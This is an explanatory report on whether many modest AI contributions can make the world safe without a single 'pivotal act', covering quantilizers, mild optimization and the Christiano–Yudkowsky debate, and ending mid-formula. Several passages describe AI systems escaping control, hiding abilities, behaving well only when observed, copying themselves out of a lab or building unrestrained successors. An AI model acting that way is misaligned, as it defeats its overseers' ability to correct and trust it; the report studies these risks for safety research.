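# Can Many Modest AI Contributions Make the World Safe Without a Single Decisive Act?

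## What the dispute is about: pivotal acts, modest AI and mild optimization

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Many fear that a very capable system without such alignment could escape human control and disempower or kill everyone. They also hope that AI will help prevent this, but they disagree about what kind of help would be enough. Some expect AI to make the world much safer through many ordinary contributions (experiments, proofs, vaccine designs, audits, draft regulations), each about as good as a skilled person's work. Others reply that the main danger would remain, because one careless developer could still build the fatal system, and that only a decisive step against every such developer would be enough.

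The disagreement bears on how hard an AI system has to search for good plans. If ordinary good work is enough, its builders can settle for a system that stops searching once it finds a decent option. If making the world safe takes a plan that no human would think of, they need a far more powerful search, which can also turn up plans that nobody would want. Much of the vocabulary for discussing both possibilities comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

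### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" goes back to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on alignment. The entry defined a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In the entry's early form, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, found this confusing. Destroying the world seemed to him drastically easier than saving it, so asking how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could produce two wildly different answers. In late 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, he edited the entry to limit the term to good acts. He noted that in conversation people usually mean something narrower, acts that end the period in which more or less anyone might suddenly kill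 everybody with advanced AI or a bioweapon.

Here, "pivotal act" has the narrower sense of one deliberate action, made possible by AI, that by itself ends or greatly reduces the danger from unaligned AI.

The words "by itself" matter. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to people stretching the term and notes that Arbital called it "guarded". Arbital's worry was that when a project turns out to be less important than its backers thought, they will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant by some longer route. Its example is a machine that proves theorems in set theory. The machine would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research, but it would be one input among many and would hardly change the odds of survival. Curing cancer would be welcome, but it also fails the test.

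An AI that scans the brains of, say, fifty researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times normal speed would count as pivotal. Those researchers could do a century of thinking in less than four days. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the situation would have changed completely.

It is harder to say whether delay alone counts as a pivotal act. The post objects to using the term for anything that postpones dangerous AI by a few years or decades. A reply to the post says such a delay could count if it came with a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

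Proponents think such a drastic act is necessary because one developer's caution does not stop careless developers. If the first laboratory able to build a dangerous system declines to do so, or builds it safely, the methods still spread, computing gets cheaper, and other groups soon reach the same point. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post critical of the idea, quotes a blunt version of the argument, in which someone stops one particular laboratory and some eager open-source project destroys the world a year later. This is why the stock example of a pivotal act is a laboratory using its AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. Yudkowsky adds that any AI able to perform such an act would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Bensinger defended the pivotal-act frame on similar grounds in the discussion under the LessWrong post. He thinks AGI,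 meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, destroys the world by default. In his view, several kinds of deliberate action could prevent this, but he sees no smooth process that leads humanity to a good future without them.

### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

Theorists often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which scores every available action by the average value of its possible results and takes the action with the highest score. This can go wrong when the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose score doesn't include market crashes. If the most profitable strategy happens to cause a crash, the maximizer picks it.

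Giving the AI a smaller goal does not solve this. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI that gets full marks as soon as one car is pink and gains nothing from a second. The AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats a 0.999 chance, so it keeps spending resources to raise the probability. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success does not help much, because extreme plans can also meet that threshold, as can building a second AI that maximizes. The desired system would paint the car and then stop because it is not trying all that hard, a property Arbital calls mild optimization.

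Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, gave the idea a mathematical form in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a paper from a workshop at the 2016 conference of AAAI, a learned society for AI research. A quantilizer is an agent that starts from a base distribution, which is the set of actions a trusted source such as a human expert might choose, with the probability of each. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution instead of taking the single best action.

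With q = 0.1, a rough version of the procedure would draw a thousand plans from a model of what a competent engineer might propose, rank them by score, discard the lowest nine hundred and pick one of the remaining hundred at random. At q = 1, the agent imitates the engineer. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximizer, but one limited to things the engineer might do. An engineer would rarely hand the job to a maximizer, so a quantilizer will rarely do so either, which is its advantage over a fixed threshold.

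The guarantee rests on one property, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the low scorers leaves a fraction q of the original probability, so the survivors' probabilities have to grow by a factor of 1/q to add up to one again. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times likelier than it was:

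Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let H(a) be the nonnegative harm from action a that the score does not measure. The base distribution's expected harm, c, is the sum of D(a) × H(a) over all actions. The quantilizer's expected harm is the same sum with Q(a) in place of D(a). Each term is at most the original term divided by q, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q.

Suppose harm is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if not, so that expected harm is the probability of catastrophe. If one in a million of the trusted expert's actions would cause a catastrophe, then c is one in a million, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's risk on that decision is at most one in 100,000. The risk reaches this limit when all the catastrophic actions are in the top-scoring tenth, because discarding the other nine tenths then removes only harmless actions and makes the catastrophic ones ten times as frequent. The limit holds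 even if nobody knows which actions are catastrophic or why, and this is the scheme's main attraction.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that may not hold. The first is a trustworthy base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, points out that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. The natural substitute is a generative model trained on what humans do, which is only as good as its imitation. The second condition is that H(a) never falls below zero. Carey shows that if the unscored effects of an action can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, quantilizing with any q below 1 loses its guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one. An expert's hidden harms may have been tolerable only because hidden benefits offset them, and a quantilizer can keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

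Common ways of mixing imitation with optimization don't make the problem easier. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of the two can settle on a single action, and Carey shows that its worst-case losses are then unbounded. In comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, someone working on a related proposal said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

Carey provides some toy-scale experimental evidence from three simulated tasks, each of which gave the learning agent a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move along. Agents that maximized the flawed score exploited it in every task (the robot leaned forward and fell over), and quantilizers working from human demonstrations beat them on the true objective in all three. Compared with plain imitation of the same demonstrations,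 a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car in a valley and a pinball game. Mild optimization therefore protected against a bad score in these tasks, but it is less clear whether it adds much to copying people, and three small games are not enough to settle that.

### The improbable feat

A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits the good it can do, because no action, good or bad, can become more than 1/q times likelier than it is under the base distribution. Call an outcome a feat if the base distribution almost never produces it, and let p be the probability that it does. A quantilizer then achieves the feat with probability at most p/q. To make success likely, its designers have to lower q to about p, which raises the limit on harm from c/q to about c/p.

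With c at one in a million, as before, and a score that ranks the feat above everything else, the figures come out like this:

| How often the base distribution produces the feat (p) | q at which the feat becomes certain | Limit on the probability of catastrophe (c/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10^-6 | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10^-12 | 1,000,000 |

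A probability cannot exceed 1, so the last two limits rule nothing out. For a feat at p = 10^-12, the limit is 1,000,000. Accepting a one per cent chance of success at the same feat requires q = 10^-10, which only lowers the limit to 10,000. Roughly speaking, the guarantee is useful only for achievements that the trusted source would produce much more often than it would produce a catastrophe.

If the bound is empty, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe the risk is tiny, because it drew only on the average harm of the base distribution. The actual risk might still be tiny.

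Taylor proved that no design does better than a quantilizer with the same information, and Carey restates the result. Any method that raises a feat's probability from p to near certainty must make at least one action about 1/p times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If that action causes the unscored harm, the method does as badly as the quantilizer would. The difficulty therefore applies to strong optimization in general, meaning any search selective enough to find outcomes that the base distribution would almost never produce. Avoiding it requires learning more about the plan itself, for instance by checking it independently before anyone acts on it.

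Arbital makes the same objection in words. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. This is a problem for pivotal acts, because a human expert would presumably almost never produce a working design for a machine that disables every advanced chip on Earth. (The trillion is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a number.) An AI mild enough for the guarantee to be meaningful will not find that design, because finding it takes a search so hard that the guarantee no longer offers useful protection.

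### Modest AI and the three views

The dilemma depends on the assumption that the world needs a feat, which one may deny. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asks readers who think humanity is on a dangerous path to consider how it might change course through many acts by many people and institutions. The post suggests that this would take more coordination than a single act but may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking. The goal would then be a transformative benefit, a gain from one act or many that is large enough to change how well civilization copes with its gravest risks.

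This report uses the term "modest AI" for the AI that might supply the many acts. Each of its contributions is about as good as a skilled human's, though it may be fast, cheap and run in many copies. The definition limits the quality of each contribution but not the number of contributions. Ten thousand copies of a system that each analyse data as well as a good statistician, at ten times the speed, are modest AI, even though together they do the work of a hundred thousand statisticians. A system is not modest if it produces even one blueprint that no team of humans would have found in a lifetime.

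Modest AI stays in the upper rows of the table. A contribution that a skilled expert would make one time in ten, or one time in a hundred, needs only a q of that size, so the limit on harm for that one decision stays low (how the risk grows over very many decisions is a separate matter). Mild optimization might therefore be enough if ordinary contributions are. But the label "modest" describes how good the work is and doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can do work of human quality without being a quantilizer or sharing its developers' aims.

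There are three positions on this question. One is that many contributions of roughly human quality can add up to transformative benefits in alignment research, biodefence and institutional capacity, so the world can become safe without any improbable feat. The opposing view is that such benefits do not stop the first careless developer of a dangerous system, and that any AI able to stop that developer is already dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out an intermediate view, that there may be a period when AI can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, and that people should use this period to prepare either to hand safety research over to AI systems or to hold back the development of more capable ones.

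## The case that many ordinary contributions are enough

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long disagreed with him, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects AI systems to eventually far exceed human ability, and he thinks they could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also doesn't count on governments. In 2019 he gave humanity about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

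He disagrees about the remedy. He argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger through several kinds of work at once, none of which has to be decisive. He thinks searching for a single decisive act leads people to tell unrealistic stories about the future and give AI laboratories bad advice.

### Research, demonstrations and free energy

Christiano names three ways for aligned AI to shorten the period in which an unaligned system could cause a catastrophe. The most direct is to advance alignment research through ordinary work such as generating ideas, finding their flaws and proposing repairs. If this produces reliable methods, developers who would otherwise have built an unaligned system can build an aligned one.

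This case assumes that researchers can make progress before a dangerous system exists. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from experiments beforehand. There is already plenty for a large number of competent researchers to work on, including small-scale models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding the inside of AI systems, and unanswered theoretical questions. Christiano thinks they can even study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers.

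Aligned AI can also help demonstrate the danger convincingly. Christiano doubts that people will agree about the risk before AI systems pose a serious threat every year, so evidence that brings agreement forward could change what developers build and what governments permit. Such a demonstration needs no improbable feat. For example, a good team might build a small system that follows its instructions when observed and breaks them when it appears to be alone. The argument is weakest on whether agreement would lead to useful action. Christiano himself says that even if everyone agreed about the risk, there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

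His remaining suggestion is that aligned AI can use up the "free energy" that might otherwise have let an unaligned AI grow explosively. Free energy here means advantages that nobody has claimed yet, such as unpatched software flaws, unnoticed profitable trades and useful inventions that no one has made. An unaligned AI entering a world full of these could gain money and power very quickly. If aligned systems had already been at work for some time, they would have patched many of the flaws and made many of the trades, leaving much less for the newcomer to take.

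Carlsmith also lists this among the ways AI could improve safety, but he doubts that it is the best use of safety researchers' effort. Businesses have commercial reasons to pursue such opportunities anyway, so extra effort may add little.

### "Like humans but faster"

Christiano had earlier described what he wants AI to do, most of which people and institutions already do. He wants it to run factories, write software, manage militaries and help with alignment. He wants it to design, negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories to reduce the risk that anyone deploys unaligned AI. He also wants it to make policy, enforce the law, forecast and respond to technological risks, award grants and run projects. He summarizes a good outcome as "like humans but faster".

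The list is deliberately broad. When Yudkowsky asks what exactly the AI is supposed to do, Christiano thinks he wants too simple an answer, because a true account of what AI does in 2030 would be about as complicated as an account of what humans did in 2020. Someone in 1800 who could see the year 2000 could not have reduced it to one plan, and would have been wrong to conclude that the modern world could not function. Christiano does concede to Yudkowsky that some proposals seem promising only because their supporters never describe a concrete scenario, and he thinks people should be very sceptical of a story that nobody can make concrete.

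Carlsmith gives more detailed examples. AI systems could prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into other computers or copy itself out of the laboratory. They could detect signs of rogue activity and attempts to manipulate people. They could help develop cheap, fast diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance and quicker vaccine production to defend against biological attacks. They could also run safety tests on new models, help rival developers find agreements that both sides prefer, and design hardware that lets inspectors check whether each side is complying.

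Nearly everything on Carlsmith's list is defensive. He also expects AI to improve civilization more generally, through greater wealth, better health and better institutions, which he thinks could matter a good deal if there is time for it before much more capable systems arrive. But its effect on the risk of losing control is indirect, since a society could become much richer and still have no way to notice a dangerous training run. He doubts that people working on safety should focus on it.

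### Why the help might arrive in time

Ordinary contributions can help only if AI is able to make them before it can take over the world. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect the ability to take over to come first. He expects AI to contribute to research in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he argues, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects AI systems to improve AI in much the same way as human researchers do, getting gradually better at it, so he sees no special threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself" and far surpasses everyone else.

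One objection is that a capable AI might hide its abilities until it is ready to strike. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out systems that hold back. He therefore expects people to see AI do something only slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines. This is a reasonable argument that AI's abilities will be visible, but a weaker one that its work will be honest, because such training also rewards work that only looks impressive.

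Christiano adds that AI can be useful without understanding the world better than people do. Because it is fast and cheap, it could transform the world while still being worse than humans in many important ways. This is very close to what this report means by modest AI. He originally wrote that such systems would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but later retracted those words.

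#### Large projects from small tasks

An ambitious project may not need an AI trained to achieve the final result by whatever means work. Christiano expects developers to train early systems on smaller tasks that give results sooner, and then to combine these abilities in large collaborative projects. Many humans would take part at first, and fewer as automation advanced. *AGI Ruin* argues that developers cannot train a system on millions of safe tasks and then expect its good behaviour to carry over to something like building nanotechnology. Christiano says this misdescribes the systems people are likely to build.

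Vaccine development is one example of how this could work. One AI system might summarize the literature on a virus, another might propose proteins to target, and others might write simulation code, plan an experiment or check the statistics. The systems' developers can score each job within minutes or days, whereas they would wait years to learn whether a whole vaccine programme had succeeded. Each system only has to do what a competent specialist might have done, and none has to search for the best way of getting a vaccine into the world.

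Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a related distinction in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* between training an AI to write the code a particular human would write in its place and training it to write whatever code achieves a given goal. Training for the goal encourages the AI to find methods that nobody foresaw, while imitation leaves much less room for that. Imitation corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 1, which copies its trusted source.

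Karnofsky also describes how a team of limited systems might do more than any of its members could alone. A slow system could consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, and a faster one could learn to imitate its choices. Other systems could summarize the analysis and divide up the next job. He warns that the team might be more dangerous as well as more powerful than any single member, depending on how its designers put it together. Evidence that each system is safe is therefore not enough to show that the team is safe.

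#### Counting work instead of years

Christiano argues that once machines do most of the research, the time available should be measured by how much thinking and acting gets done rather than in calendar years. If AI makes everything move ten times as fast, the two years from 2045 to 2047 allow as much work as twenty years do today. He is responding to people who think a decisive act is urgent, who often point to how little time there will be and ask why humanity would be prepared by 2047 if it was not by 2045.

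He applies the same reasoning to protection. He thinks new technologies will make it easier to cause disasters, but that societies will respond first with technical defences, then with laws and treaties on particular dangers, and perhaps eventually with a strong world government. These measures might hold for "subjective" decades or centuries, his term for time measured by the work done in it. That could be a short time by the calendar, but the people and machines living through it would have had a long time to prepare.

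The argument depends on two conditions. First, the AI doing the thinking has to represent human interests well enough for its hundred years of thought to count as progress for humanity. Christiano says this too, and adds that without such an AI everyone is probably dead anyway. Second, machines have to be able to speed up the protective work, but legislatures and clinical trials do not automatically run ten times faster because research does.

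#### Keeping pace with dangerous work

Critics also ask why AI should help safety more than it helps dangerous research. A better coding assistant is as useful to people building a system that could end the world as it is to people working on alignment. Christiano answers that AI only needs to accelerate good work at the same rate as it accelerates dangerous technology. He expects it to automate his own job as well as the jobs of people making AI more capable.

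A little arithmetic shows what this does and doesn't establish. Suppose that at human speed the necessary protection takes S years to develop and the dangerous system takes D years. If AI makes the protective work s times as fast and the dangerous work d times as fast, the protection arrives first when

S/s < D/d

With s equal to d, the speed-ups cancel out. The years below are invented for illustration:

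| Years of protective work needed | Years until the dangerous system, at human speed | Speed-up of protective work | Speed-up of dangerous work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | Protection in 2 years, danger in 3 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | Protection in 4 years, danger in 3 |
| 20 | 30 | 5 | 10 | Protection in 4 years, danger in 3 |

Equal acceleration thus leaves the order of arrival unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether humanity solves the problem in time. Christiano uses this point to answer the claim that faster research is fatal in itself, and it is enough for that purpose. He accepts that it doesn't solve the alignment problem.

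Carlsmith worries about the case in the last row of the table. He thinks that if alignment research has to wait for human judgement at every step while capabilities research does not, AI will probably soon become too capable to control, unless developers hold back a great deal. "Keeping pace" is therefore a more demanding condition than it sounds.

### Many actors instead of one

Carlsmith calls the overall picture a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". The improvements that save the world, if it needs saving, could come from a very large assortment of undramatic actions by many people and AI systems. He credits the idea to Christiano and to Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who wrote *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

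Critch separates the result from the way of reaching it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the world's networks become far more secure and electromagnetic pulse emitters spread around the world can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the job, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

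He has practical reasons for preferring a process. A laboratory known to be planning to burn the world's GPUs would frighten everyone else, since it might destroy the world by mistake. Rivals would race to carry out their own drastic act first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for the greater good. A process involving many institutions can make changes piece by piece, so nobody faces a sudden change to the whole world.

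Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could by itself prevent every dangerous AI. He sees this as a reason not to want any single actor to try.

Christiano similarly argues that many proposed pivotal acts have a laboratory gain overwhelming force and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A laboratory with that much force could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments to restrict dangerous computing would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to humanity's survival overall.

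In the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky was skeptical of the immune system. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a proposal can seem less frightening simply because it is vague. Another commenter noted that a system for detecting rogue AI across the world would have to be complicated, and that a very capable AI could probably hack it.

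These objections seriously weaken the example. Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe so that he could discuss how people might bring it about. His argument gives good reasons to prefer shared action where it can reach the goal. It does not show that enough states would agree to such a system without coercion, and he says he isn't predicting success.

### Drexler's AI services

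The idea that powerful results can come from many limited systems is older than the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a version of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, and objects to picturing it as one mind with its own goals.

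A service performs a bounded task. Translation software, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing a lot of history, chemistry and psychology may help it translate better, but doesn't give it a reason to pursue plans in the outside world. Developers can build complex services by combining specialized ones, including some that coordinate the others.

Drexler applies this to AI research too. AI can take over human tasks one at a time, including the tasks that make up AI research. Designing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI could therefore improve AI very fast without any single program rewriting itself. The finished products would be stable and have specific purposes, so developers could test them thoroughly before release.

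This resembles Christiano's large projects made from small tasks. But Drexler's services are not modest AI, because he expects them to become superintelligent. On his account, the boundary around the task makes them safe. He argues that strong optimization can also act as a constraint, since a system tuned hard for a narrow job with limited resources gains nothing by doing anything else. A quantilizer stays close to what a trusted human would do, but a bounded design service could produce a blueprint that no human team would have found. Whoever built the design would have to deal with the consequences.

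Drexler also argues that a "well-prepared world" with security services of superintelligent quality need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent that a careless developer builds later. This depends on the services coming first, and he acknowledges that they could also help people build dangerous agents. In 2023 he wrote that language models had made general agents look easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though he saw little need for them. That makes it harder to count on the services coming first.

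### Speeding up good work and matching unaligned rivals

The case for many contributions includes two claims that require very different things of AI. The speed-up claim is that AI can make the world much safer by doing more of the useful work that skilled people already do. The parity claim is that aligned AI can be roughly as capable as any unaligned AI that exists at the same time, so that people using it can defend themselves.

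Christiano wants AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as an unaligned AI would. Humans could then expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He calls this "competitive" alignment, and recommends that researchers work towards it from day to day instead of imagining how their AI might carry out one particular pivotal act.

The argument for alignment research and demonstrations of danger depends mostly on the speed-up claim, because more good experiments are worth having even if a stronger system exists somewhere else. The argument for using up free energy depends on how capable the aligned systems are compared with unaligned ones. If the aligned systems in the economy are about as good as human experts, they will take the opportunities that human experts can find. A much more capable unaligned system will find others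 that they have left.

Modest AI can provide parity with unaligned systems only while those systems are modest too. The capability needed for parity rises whenever somebody builds a stronger unaligned system, and Christiano expects no strong technological barrier around the human level. Once unaligned systems pass that level, modest AI is no longer competitive in quality.

Greater numbers make up for some of this. Christiano's standard assumes that the hostile coalition is smaller, so the defenders have more computers and factories, and many competent systems can patch a great deal of software. But some contests depend on finding one better plan. Suppose the defenders ask a million copies of a modest AI for a plan each and carry out the one with the highest score. They can be up to a million times more likely to carry out any given plan than if they had asked only one copy. A quantilizer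 with q at one in a million has the same limit, and it guarantees nothing about a catastrophe whose original probability was one in a million. Choosing the best of a million plans therefore amounts to strong optimization, even though the same copies can all remain modest when they work on separate problems.

Parity also conflicts with deliberate limits on AI. Karnofsky expects systems without such limits to become more powerful eventually, and thinks that in a competitive world people will get more done with them. Competitive alignment has to produce a system that matches those unlimited rivals and still does what its developers intend, which means solving the alignment problem for AI of full strength. Christiano believes that Yudkowsky's deep scepticism about this is the core of their disagreement. (Bensinger replied to him that even equal capability would not be enough if attackers have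 the advantage.)

Supporters of the many-contributions view can put the two claims in sequence. Modest AI first speeds up alignment research, and the results later make it safe to build aligned systems that can match unaligned ones. Karnofsky similarly hopes that developers will rely on limited AI until they know how to make more powerful AI safe. But he points out that limited systems able to do huge amounts of alignment research might also do huge amounts of research on making AI more capable. The leading developers would therefore have to put the safety work first, and he finds it very hard to predict whether they will be that cautious.

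## The case that only a decisive act is enough

Karnofsky doubts that the leading developers will put safety work first. Yudkowsky thinks that even very cautious leaders would not be enough, because others will soon be able to build the same systems. He discussed this with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in September 2021, and they later published the transcript. Yudkowsky said that once AI can reach dangerously superhuman levels, there will at best be three months to two years when only a very few actors have it. During that time, he said, somebody has to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world. He added that if this didn't take superintelligence, people could do it now, and as far as he could tell, no such human action exists.

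### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but this passage and his 2022 list together give an argument of roughly this form:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to do so too.
2. Unless something stops them, at least one of them will build it and lose control of it.
3. Humanity therefore survives only if somebody stops all of them in time.
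4. Nothing that people can do without AI will stop them. If such an action existed, people could take it today.
5. The first developers must therefore use their AI to do something that people cannot do for themselves.
6. An AI able to do that could also kill everyone, so nobody can rely on its being too weak to cause harm.

It follows that somebody has to align a dangerous AI on the first real attempt and then carry out a pivotal act with it.

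Yudkowsky supports the opening premise by noting that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. In MIRI's current edition of the list, he expects five other actors to have the capability two years after the leader, and weaker and weaker actors to gain it later. He says an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

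Bensinger allows a little more time. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. He says much of the difficulty comes from this time pressure, because with decades to spare, people could try several approaches, learn from their failures and build political support. He wants a pivotal act to create a pause long enough for alignment research to succeed, and he would accept some other way of getting that pause.

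Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is lower than readers often assume. He would accept an AI that performs the pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He uses burning all GPUs as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation. He told Ngo that an AI would be easier to align for the act he actually has in mind, but that this act would be no more acceptable politically.

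Even if unaided people cannot make the world safe (premise 4), it doesn't follow that the AI has to produce plans of superhuman quality (premise 5). People may be unable to do something because no human could think of it, or because there aren't enough skilled humans to do it in time. For example, no existing workforce could check every line of the software that runs the world's power grids, but each part of the job takes only ordinary skill, so modest AI could do work like this.

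### The "pivotal weak act"

In item 7 of his list, Yudkowsky denies that any "pivotal weak act" exists (MIRI's later edition calls it a "pivotal weak use"). He means an act that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous, that would prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later, and that people cannot simply do now. He thinks nobody has found one because there isn't one, and he sees no reason why there should be.

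He argues that the other developers don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as the people trying. To beat them, those people would need a system that can work out things they were not close to working out themselves. He thinks letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments would be "cool", but that some laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

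In item 11, he adds that developers can safely give an AI millions of practice runs only on cheap and harmless tasks. They cannot let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. An AI that performs such an act must therefore remain capable and well behaved in a situation very different from anything in its training.

Readers of the list objected that it is hard to prove that no pivotal weak act exists. Failing to find one after years of looking is some evidence, but the people looking were a small group with similar assumptions. Others defended Yudkowsky with more general arguments. One said that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment cannot do anything a committed group of humans couldn't. Another said that an AI able to disrupt every other laboratory's plans should also be able to disrupt its owner's plans, and could probably take control of its owner's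 data centre.

These are good arguments against a weak AI that overpowers the world's laboratories, but they are weaker against ways of stopping a laboratory without overpowering it. *Pivotal Act Intentions*, an essay critical of such projects, gives as one example an AI-written mass media campaign that gets competing companies shut down by legal means. Such a campaign might need superhuman persuasion, but ordinary arguments might be enough if the public was already alarmed.

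#### Whether political will is what is missing

Another reader asked why anyone would turn to nanotechnology before trying to talk to the people who run the leading laboratories, when there should be hundreds of requests, bargains and compromises to try first. On this view, people are already able to stop and only have to decide to do so.

The reply was that this would mean uprooting an entire research field. The benefits of AI are large, and both the United States and China regard it as a competitive advantage. A new company needs only to convince some investors to get started. Nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous, and secret work on it would be hard to detect. The respondent said it took 13 years after the discovery of the ozone hole to reach general agreement on banning the chemicals responsible, and thought even that looked optimistic for an agreement between governments on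 AI.

This is a strong case that agreement will be difficult. But it changes premise 4 from a claim about what people can do to a prediction about what they will do. The prediction may well be right, but it leaves more room for modest contributions. Better inspection methods would reduce one of the listed obstacles, and clearer evidence about which systems are dangerous would reduce another. Neither would pass Yudkowsky's test, because neither would stop a reckless developer by itself.

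### Why not ask the AI to solve alignment?

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Christiano hopes for something similar. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's proposal is more dangerous than building nanotechnology. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he thinks a powerful mind working in those areas will easily see ways to do harm. He hopes that humanity, if it survives at all, will do so by using superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considers less dangerous but still lethally so.

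Ngo suggested that an AI might become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought that if aliens promised to save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a fairly shallow system might find the proof by combining a vast memory for patterns with a very deep search. But he didn't think helping to solve alignment was much like proving such a theorem.

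Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Modest AI lies between the two, since its work is as good as a skilled professional's. Whether it can do enough therefore depends largely on whether useful alignment research takes an Einstein or many competent people. Christiano expects the competent people to be enough. When Ngo and Yudkowsky spoke, GPT-3 was their main example of a general language model, so neither had much evidence about how a system capable of serious research would behave.

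Bensinger also doubts mild optimization, which limits how hard an AI tries. He thinks this may make the AI useless, and that an AI that seems mild may prefer to build a successor that isn't, or to stop being mild itself. Developers could try to make it want to stay mild, but he considers this an unusually hard alignment problem because mildness interferes with doing the job well. A quantilizer partly addresses the worry about successors, but not at the values of q that a pivotal act needs.

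### How much depends on a sudden takeoff

If one laboratory's AI moves far ahead of all others within a few weeks, nobody will have anything comparable to use against it, and what it does will decide the future. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano on most of these questions, made this point in a review of their disagreement. She thinks the idea of a pivotal act makes less sense if AI improves gradually and many people adopt each advance before the next one arrives.

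Kosoy considers a fairly sudden takeoff plausible, and offers a model of how it could happen. Christiano had described AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but becomes infinite at a definite date. In a simple version,

dx/dt = kx²

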